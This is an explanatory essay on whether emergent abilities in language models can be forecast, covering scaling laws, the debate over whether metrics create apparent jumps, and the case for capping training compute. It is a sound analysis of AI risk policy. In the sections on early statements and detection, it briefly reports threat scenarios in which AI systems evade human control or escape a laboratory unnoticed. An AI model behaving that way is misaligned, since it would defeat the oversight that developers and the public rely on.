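# Unpredictable emergence of AI capabilities with scale as a reason to cap training now

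## The argument for a cap and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generally become more capable as developers train them with more computation. Part of that improvement is regular enough that engineers can use a few small training runs to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text. Some skills improve less predictably. Performance on them stayed near zero through a long series of increasingly large models, then rose within one or two steps up in size. Researchers call such skills emergent abilities. Since 2023, some writers have cited them to argue that if nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a model that can help design a biological weapon or evade human control, developers should stop making training runs larger.

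### Training, loss and scaling laws

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) credits the early stages of training with "broad predictive competence and knowledge". In post-training, developers finetune the base model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Elicitation is the wider term for using prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do.

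Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that corresponds to roughly 300 billion tokens of text.

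The loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. The loss is also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of one eighth every time, its loss is ln 8, about 2.08, and its perplexity is 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

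A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or data. For compute it can take this form:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss that a model reaches with it. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The constant a sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and b sets how fast the curve comes down. Engineers find E, a and b by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. On a plot of L(C) − E against C with both axes logarithmic, the points fall on a straight line with slope −b. If b were 0.05 (an illustrative value), ten times the compute would remove about 11 per cent of the gap between the loss and its floor, and halving the gap would take about a million times the compute.

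Scaling curves for the loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei and colleagues, but only under certain conditions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because too little of one limits the gain from the others. The curve's constants also depend on the training recipe, and a better recipe has a lower curve. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic estimates from its own measurements that its recipe needs 15 to 127 times less compute to match the loss of four open-weight models. A scaling law fitted to one recipe therefore can't be used to predict loss from compute across the whole industry.

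A model's performance on particular tasks can change a lot while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Suppose that answers to addition problems make up one token in 100,000, and that a larger model cuts the average error on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The model has learned to add, but this lowers its overall loss by only 0.000025, too little to notice on the curve. A scaling law can therefore predict the loss exactly without predicting whether the model can add. A model's ability on a particular task, as opposed to its loss, is called downstream skill.

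### Abruptness and forecastability

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As scale increases, performance stays close to chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

That definition joins two properties, abruptness and forecastability. A skill is abrupt if it goes from absent to strong over a narrow range of scale. It is forecastable if someone can state the scale at which it will appear before anyone trains a model of that scale. Wei and colleagues use the word "thus" to infer from abruptness that a skill can't be forecast, but the definition establishes only that one method of forecasting fails. If the score is zero for every small model, a forecaster can't predict from that score alone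 where the rise will begin. The forecaster might still be able to predict it from the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, the model's results on easier versions of the task, or a theory of how the skill forms.

Four cases show how the two properties come apart.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission to argue that a smoothly rising quantity can have violent results. If each neutron gives rise to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, about 0.004 per cent of the original number remain after a thousand generations. If each gives rise to 1.01, there are about 21,000 times the original number. The comparison supports the claim that smooth inputs can produce sudden effects, but not the claim that those effects must come as a surprise, because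 physicists have a theory that puts the threshold at exactly one and lets them calculate beforehand which arrangement of uranium will reach it.

Improvement on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence, was abrupt and unforeseen. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault and proposed a different kind of model as a remedy. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later scored well above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without any such redesign, so the proposed remedy was not needed.

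Accuracy on several popular benchmarks seems to improve gradually and predictably with scale. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

The remaining combination, gradual and unforeseen, is harder to document. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as recommendation systems, a task nobody had trained them for, and were surprised to find that the models got steadily better at it as they grew. This is a weak example because nobody had recorded a forecast that could fail. It does show that a skill can grow steadily while no one is measuring it, and people can't use a steady trend to forecast a skill they haven't thought to measure.

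Wei and colleagues also caution that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Better data can make the same ability appear with less compute, so any such scale applies only to a given way of training.

### The argument in steps

The danger point is the level of training at which a model first has a skill that could cause a catastrophe. A cap is a limit on training that developers may not exceed, whatever quantity is used to measure the training.

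1. The loss of a larger model is predictable, but its skills are not.
2. Some of the skills still to come are dangerous.
3. Nobody can say at what scale the dangerous skills will appear.
4. A model may do harm before anyone finds out that it has such a skill.
5. Training should therefore stop at a scale that developers have already reached.

Premise 1 is not enough to establish premise 3. Most skills could be hard to predict while the few that matter for catastrophe, which researchers study far more closely, are not. Conversely, forecasters might do well on familiar benchmarks and still miss a dangerous skill because no benchmark for it exists. A forecast can also be useful without locating the danger point precisely. If it places that point between ten and a thousand times today's compute, the next doubling is probably safe.

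The argument depends heavily on premise 4. Without it, a developer could train a larger model, test it in isolation, and stop on finding something dangerous. Not knowing beforehand the scale at which models become dangerous would then be inconvenient and expensive. It becomes a reason to stop in advance only if tests may miss a dangerous skill, or if harm can occur during training or testing.

The conclusion also relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the scale already reached is safe. The evidence for this is that people have trained and used models of that size without catastrophe, but it covers only the capabilities people have elicited so far and the training recipes developers have used so far. The second is a judgement that the risk from larger models outweighs the good they would do, which a cap would give up.

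### Early statements

Ganguli and colleagues, all then at the AI company Anthropic, described the contrast between loss and skills in 2022. In one of their main examples, three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. Another example was DeepMind's Gopher, tested on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge for which guessing would score 25 per cent. It scored under 30 per cent at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60 per cent at 280 billion. Three or four results from models so far apart in size cannot show how suddenly the scores rose between them.

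Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictable loss encourages investment in larger models, because investors can be fairly sure that a larger model will be better overall. But specific skills are unpredictable, so investors cannot tell what the model will do once people use it. The paper also held that some skills stay hidden after training until somebody happens to supply the right input. For example, the video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 finetuned for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found that they could steer it to any subject. Ganguli and colleagues offered this as a reason for policy interventions to make deployment safer, but they did not ask for a cap.

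In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. This amounts to a temporary cap at the scale of the time, though the letter defined the limit by reference to a model and gave no figure for compute. The letter objected to a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", but it discussed propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control at greater length.

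Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on AI alignment since 2001, thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), published in TIME a week later, he argued that the thresholds that matter lie beyond human-level intelligence and may not be obvious. "We definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when", he wrote, and a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. These claims match premises 3 and 4 almost word for word. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use, which governments would lower as training algorithms became more efficient. This goes beyond a cap at today's scale, and it depends on his further belief that the first failure with a superhuman system would kill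 everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it. A reader who rejects that belief can still accept that nobody can calculate the thresholds, but would have a weaker reason to stop training.

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, later added to the book's website, makes a version of the point about detection. It describes AI systems that become able to automate all of AI research and slip out of control inside a laboratory, with no earlier accident to alert the world. It compares this to primate evolution, in which brains crossed some threshold between chimpanzee and human with little outward change except size. The scenario explains how a dangerous skill could go unnoticed, but the likelihood of that depends on how closely developers watch their models during training, and the analogy with brains is not evidence about that.

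The same worry about unpredictability led Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, to a different policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after release. The group pointed out that nobody can test a model for every task it might do well, and that its abilities keep growing after release as users finetune it, connect it to tools, or discover that asking it to reason step by step improves its answers. They saw no rigorous method for telling, before training, whether a planned model would be dangerous.

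So they accepted something close to premises 1 to 4 and concluded that governments should regulate. Their proposal has three parts: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and enforcement, which might include requiring licences to deploy or even develop a model. They would use a compute threshold, possibly 10^26 FLOP, to trigger oversight, and developers could train past it under supervision. They also suggest something closer to a cap, which is that developers avoid large jumps by limiting each new model to a set multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe. This limit would rise each time a model passed its tests.

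They also wanted developers to run small-scale experiments to predict what a large training run would produce before starting it. That advice makes sense only if forecasting works at least some of the time. They therefore disagreed with advocates of a cap mainly about premise 4, which concerns whether risk assessment, outside scrutiny and monitoring can find a dangerous skill soon enough to act on it. They thought such measures would reduce the risk but did not claim they would eliminate it.

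People still make the argument. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, of November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on development based partly on perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the accompanying graph.

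### What the evidence has to settle

A skill may seem to rise abruptly partly because of how it is scored. An all-or-nothing metric gives no credit for a partly correct answer, while a continuous metric, such as the probability given to the right answer, shows small improvements. Anderljung and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Even so, a continuous metric that rises early could serve as a warning.

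One question is whether anyone can forecast a named skill in a large model, when the forecaster knows what to measure and can measure it in smaller models. The useful evidence is a prediction that someone made before the large model existed and then checked against it, including the size of the error. A curve fitted to old results is much weaker evidence.

Premise 3 is most plausible when the question is which skills will appear. A good method for forecasting arithmetic does not help predict a skill that nobody has thought to list, or one that every existing model lacks so completely that there is nothing to extrapolate from. Successful forecasts of named skills would therefore not refute the premise.

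Another question is whether developers find a dangerous skill before it does harm. They have time to respond to a skill no one predicted if testers discover it on the first day, in a model that cannot yet reach the outside world. They do not have time if the skill surfaces months after release or if the model first uses it during the test.

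## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and whether the scoring creates them

### The curves published in 2022

Much of the debate about sudden skills goes back to eight graphs that Wei and colleagues published in 2022. Each graph plots the performance of a series of models on a single task against training compute on a logarithmic scale, with one point per model. The models had no extra training for the task. Their prompts contained a few worked examples and then a new case to solve, a method called few-shot prompting.

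Four of the tasks came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. They were arithmetic, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The other four were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully; a task in which a model applies ideas such as compass directions to a grid drawn in text; MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects; and Word in Context. On all eight, smaller models scored about the same as random guessing, and at least one larger model scored well above that.

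The points came from five families of models, some of them with very few members.

| Family | Number of models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Increase in compute from second-largest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 14-fold |
| LaMDA (Google) | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 5-fold |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 43-fold |
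| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 66-fold |
| PaLM (Google) | 3 | 8 billion to 540 billion | 9-fold |

Gopher has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so its MMLU score could have started to rise anywhere in a 43-fold range of compute. There is also only one model of each size, so the curves can't show how much a score would vary if developers repeated the training from a different random start.

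The arithmetic task mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size up to 6.7 billion parameters (1.2 × 10^22 FLOP), then clearly above zero at 13 billion, with about twice the compute. LaMDA stayed close to zero from 3.3 × 10^18 to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a range of nearly four orders of magnitude, and rose at about 10^23 FLOP, with 68 billion parameters. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model took almost exactly as much compute to train as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, but only the GPT-3 model scored clearly above zero. A forecast of LaMDA's improvement based on the GPT-3 curve would have underestimated the compute needed by a factor of about five.

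Even for GPT-3, most of the climb in three-digit addition came between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, where the family has no models.

Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves. Two of them did this by hand and classed a task as sudden only if both were confident. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and jumped on 25 with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model. On a further group, scores jumped only with PaLM, and on others no model did better than chance. They left out 40 tasks, for instance because the results were too noisy to classify.

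A task's subject was a poor predictor of whether performance would jump or improve smoothly. Tasks involving analogies and word senses were among the most likely to show a jump. Jumps were fairly uncommon in arithmetic and mathematics, although some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic. Even similar tasks could differ, with "simple arithmetic" listed as smooth and "modified arithmetic" as sudden. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, trained with more compute, did not. So in 2022, neither the kind of task nor the size of the model reliably indicated when a skill would appear.

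The BIG-bench researchers had already suspected that the scoring was partly responsible. Wei and colleagues checked by measuring LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six tasks on which it had improved suddenly. On all six, the loss fell with size even among models whose official score was still at chance, so the small models were improving in a way the score did not measure. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also changed slope at the model size where the score jumped.

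They then rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit to answers resembling the right one, and the jumps occurred at the same points as before. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because many of the tasks with sudden jumps were classification tasks, which do not require the model to get every part of a long answer right.

### How exact scoring can turn a smooth rise into a jump

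Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) expressed the suspicion mathematically and developed it much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their argument has three steps.

Suppose that a model's loss per token on a task falls smoothly as the model grows. If N is the number of parameters, the loss might follow a power law:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N increases. The argument holds for any formula in which the loss falls smoothly.

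A loss of −ln p per token means that the model gives the correct token this probability:

p(N) = exp(−ℓ(N))

This also rises smoothly, towards 1.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long (L is a number of tokens here, not a loss) and that the researcher counts it as correct only if every token is correct. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

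accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L·ℓ(N))

The table works this out for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability that each token is right, p | Loss per token, −ln p | Probability that the whole answer is right, p^10 | Average number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) | Average number of right answers in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 | 35 |
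| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 90 |

Raising p, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 3 percentage points to the share of answers that are entirely correct, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Both changes reduce the average number of wrong tokens by two per answer. An observer who sees only the share of correct answers could conclude that the model barely improved in the first case and suddenly acquired a skill in the second.

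A small test set makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. With 100 questions, a score can change only in steps of one percentage point. A model whose true accuracy is 0.001 has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero, and the test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one correct answer. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a model lacks the skill entirely or that it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and finer measurement can distinguish the two.

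Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute the apparent jumps to researchers testing too few large models. If accuracy rises from 3 to 90 per cent between two neighbouring points on a graph, the rise looks sudden even if models of intermediate size would have shown a gradual improvement.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation because the answer is often a single letter. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from 0 to 1 on that question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a continuous score passing a threshold. This explains a jump on one question well, but a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. If the model crosses the threshold on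 easy questions before hard ones, the average should rise gradually. Many questions would have to cross at about the same scale for the average to jump, and the threshold does not explain why they would.

The p^L formula is also an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors on different tokens are not independent. And the exponent has much less effect on short answers than on long ones. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose from under 1 per cent to 8 and then 80 per cent. If each answer is three independent digits, the probability of getting each digit right is the cube root of the accuracy, which gives at most 0.22, then 0.43, then 0.93. This rise is far more gradual, but the success rate on each digit still roughly doubles between 6 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the formula does not explain that increase.

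### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 models, the source of the earliest examples. They had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Accuracy, which required the whole answer to be right, rose sharply with model size for answers of four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance on accuracy, including those that had seemed unable to do the task, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L.

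This is good evidence that the small models scored zero partly because of how they were measured. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth, because OpenAI's public interface then offered only four models of the family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. It did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where the original arithmetic curve turned upward. Four points with a 26-fold gap before the last one fit a smooth curve, but they also fit one that bends within the gap.

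The team next looked across BIG-bench. If a jump reflects a real change in a model, it ought to appear whichever reasonable metric one uses. To search for jumps they borrowed a score from the BIG-bench researchers, which divides the total change across model sizes by the size of a typical step:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. Results of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 60 per cent give a score of about 83, because nearly all of the change comes in one step. Results of 1, 16, 31, 46 and 60 per cent rise by the same total but give a score of only about 4.

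Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence by this measure. Only 4 of the 39 appeared in a list of sudden skills that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand. Two of those 4, the all-or-nothing metrics multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. That figure is much stronger evidence that the scoring creates the jumps if BIG-bench uses those two metrics for a minority of its tasks than if it uses them for most.

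Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored four multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump, using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score takes the difference between the probability a model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, then adds up the squares of these differences, so a lower score is better.

Finally, they tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of pictures reconstructed to within a fixed error, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character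 in a group correctly. A harsh metric can therefore produce a jump when the underlying improvement is gradual. These experiments don't establish that harsh metrics produced the jumps in language models. That claim depends on the GPT-3 and BIG-bench results.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises a statistical worry. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives a million, which is too many). With so many curves and so few points on each, some will appear to jump by chance.

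The team wrote in the paper that earlier claims of emergence "might likely be a mirage", but that its results did not show that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, was bolder. It quoted the open letter calling for a pause and suggested that readers could set aside the letter's worry about unpredictable models. Schaeffer told the institute that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

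Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how the curves for existing models would change under a different metric, and their experiments confirmed those predictions. They did not use small models to predict the score of a larger model that had not yet been trained, so the experiments do not show that this can be done.

### Why exact answers still matter

Jason Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, published on his website. He accepts that some jumps disappear under a softer metric but argues that they still matter, because for many tasks people want the exact answer. A user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add.

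That seems right about arithmetic, and it applies more strongly to danger. If a harmful plan fails unless every step succeeds, the probability of harm follows the all-or-nothing curve, and we are much safer while models still fail at the last step. A softer metric may show steady progress towards completing that step without making the change any less abrupt for the people affected.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected to treating a jump in an exact score as evidence of unpredictability when the shape of the metric would lead one to expect the jump. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they never told researchers to stop using exact scores. Wei's point about what users want does not answer their objection, but another of his points does.

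Wei writes that a smooth metric would matter a great deal if researchers could use it to predict the exact score. They would need to measure the loss on a task in several small models, extrapolate it to a large one, and convert the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. He had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. In 2022 his team measured the loss on six tasks where accuracy jumped suddenly. The loss improved early, but the team could not predict from the small models where the jump would occur. A smooth curve suggests that a jump will come eventually, but researchers cannot tell when from the curve alone.

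Wei also doubts that every jump has a smooth curve underneath. On transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, LaMDA's loss bends sharply at the scale where the official score jumps, and metrics that give partial credit show the same threshold. Those metrics are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can also penalize small errors heavily. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE-L-Sum, a partial-credit metric used in BIG-bench, fell steeply when the error per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. The bend in the loss is harder to dismiss, because loss is the kind of continuous metric that was supposed to remove the jump.

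Wei's other example is a group of tasks on which scores fall across several model sizes and then rise sharply. A forecaster who extended the early part of such a curve would predict the wrong direction. Wei doubts that a different metric would make these curves look predictable, though he had not tried one.

Wei redrew the arithmetic curve with an ordinary axis instead of a logarithmic one and still found a sharp rise between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. Some critics had argued that the logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples of compute, could make a gradual rise look steep. Others had argued that the rise would look continuous if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size, since nobody expects one extra parameter to take a model from guessing to mastery. Wei agrees that this is probably true, but answers that developers in practice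 increase model size by factors of two to eight. If the whole rise fits inside one such step, it will surprise the developer whether or not it is mathematically continuous.

### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, plotted skill against the loss a model reached in pretraining. They used loss rather than compute because two models can use the same compute and end up with different losses if one has more parameters and the other is trained on more text.

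They trained more than 30 models from scratch, using the same text, tokenizer and architecture for all of them. Three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, four parts English to one part Chinese. The team saved and tested a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, so one training run gave dozens of data points. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The measurements are much denser than those behind the 2022 curves, and they avoid the differences in training data that make GPT-3 and LaMDA hard to compare.

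The tests were 12 sets of questions, six in English and six in Chinese. On each one, models with the same loss had nearly the same score, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On these, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, and improved after that.

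To test whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same threshold, and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but this doesn't necessarily support the critics, because a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a test where each of four options is right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a squared error of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, so its average Brier score is 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is half the error, though neither model has any information about which answer is right.

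On this view, only a Brier score below 0.75 counts as skill on a four-option test, and models reached that level only after their loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks whose jumps had vanished under the Brier score. They assume that Schaeffer's team divided the score by the number of options, in which case guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model scored below those figures. If that assumption is right, the rescored graphs show the smaller models smoothly approaching the level of guessing and only the largest doing better, so the original claim that skill appears late still holds for those tasks.

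They make a related criticism of an analysis by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, which found that the perplexity of correct answers falls smoothly with scale on almost all BIG-bench tasks. The perplexity of incorrect answers fell too. A model can get better at predicting English, and so assign a higher probability to all four options, before it can tell which one is true. A multiple-choice test only measures whether it can pick the true one. The 2022 loss measurements have the same weakness, because Wei and colleagues saw the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers move together at first and separate only at the scale where accuracy rose.

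This is the best evidence that some late starts are not produced by the metric, but it has limits. The team used continuous metrics on only two of the four tests with a threshold, both multiple-choice exams. The mathematics problems were scored only by exact match, so the p^L argument could explain some of the flat part of the curve. Results from two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, confirmed that models with equal loss have about equal skill. They could not confirm the thresholds, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released the copies saved partway through training that the test needs.

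The team also found something short of a jump. Scores stayed flat for a long stretch, then climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. The skill is therefore hard to forecast from its own earlier scores, though it isn't especially abrupt once it arrives. This is bad news for anyone hoping for an early warning, because observers could not see the improvement coming during the flat stretch, even from the probability of the correct answer.

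The loss could still help a forecaster in a different way. If a skill begins at a known threshold η, and the loss follows the scaling law E + a·C^(−b), then setting the two equal gives the compute at which the skill begins:

C* = (a / (η − E))^(1/b)

The formula is sensitive to errors in η − E. If b is 0.05, the exponent 1/b is 20, so a 5 per cent error changes the answer by a factor of nearly three. An estimate that rough would still be useful to a developer who wants to know whether a skill is one training run away or several.

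Finding η is harder. Because the small models in this experiment began to improve at the same loss as the large one, a developer could train a small model for a long time, note the loss at which it starts to answer exam questions, and predict when a larger model trained on the same text will do so. This would take much less compute than training the larger model. By the usual rule of thumb, the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, against 4.8 × 10^23 for the largest. But the method works only for a skill that begins at a loss some small model can reach. If a dangerous skill begins at a lower loss than any model has yet achieved, developers could not find its threshold this way.

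The figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other developers' models. The loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses between models trained on different text. They also say their results don't guarantee that new thresholds will appear at larger scales. This weakens the case for expecting further surprises, but it doesn't help forecasters rule them out.

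### Later criticism

Researchers from complexity science have objected to the word "emergent". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain that in their field a property is emergent when a system reorganises so that a shorter, coarser description is enough to predict what it does. For example, engineers can work out how water flows through a pipe from its mass, pressure and a few other quantities, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden change.

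A sudden change is also not sufficient for emergence in the physicist's sense. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that does not work until somebody writes its last control loop. Its performance goes from nothing to complete in one step, although the programmer built it piece by piece and nothing emerged. Training might assemble a skill in a similar way. Finding out would require looking inside the network for a new and simpler organisation, which benchmark curves do not show.

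They also question Wei and colleagues' comparison with phase transitions, such as the freezing of water. Cooling water varies one quantity, its temperature, but the single "scale" axis on a graph stands for billions of interdependent parameters and a body of text with its own structure. Two models at the same point on that axis can have learned from different text, as the arithmetic results for GPT-3 and LaMDA suggest. Compute is then an imperfect proxy for whatever produces the skill, which matters for any cap set in FLOP.

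Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical about emergence, but they write that researchers have no theory for predicting which tasks a model will master just by getting larger and which need a qualitative change inside the network. Researchers can therefore stop calling skills "emergent" and still be unable to predict what the next model will do.

Another criticism is that many sudden skills come from the same few general abilities. Larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt to work out what the user wants and, once trained to follow instructions, at doing what the prompt says. Krakauer and colleagues report the argument that these two improvements are predictable and account for many of the abilities on the 2022 list. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise breaks some of them down into memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples. If that is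 right, forecasters may need to track only a few general abilities instead of a separate curve for every benchmark. A jump on a new benchmark would also often show when a model came to understand the test's format, and the model may have had the underlying knowledge earlier.

The same text lists checks that a claim of emergence should survive: replacing exact scores with continuous ones where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking inside the network for quantities that change before the visible jump. Pooling easy and hard questions can create the appearance of a threshold when the curve for each group is smoother. The 2022 curves pass few of these checks, mostly because nobody applied them at the time. The MMLU result of Du and colleagues holds up under continuous scoring, but they did not report results by question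 difficulty.

Surveys of the field take a middle position. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, treat the choice of metric as at least part of the explanation, but also give examples of emergence under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says that metrics explain some reported cases but not all, because other researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations.

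However, much of that newer evidence comes from watching a single model learn rather than comparing models of different sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. This makes it hard to argue that networks always improve gradually and that harsh scoring creates every jump. It is less useful for predicting whether a model with ten times the compute will have a skill that its predecessor lacked.

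### What a smooth curve does not provide

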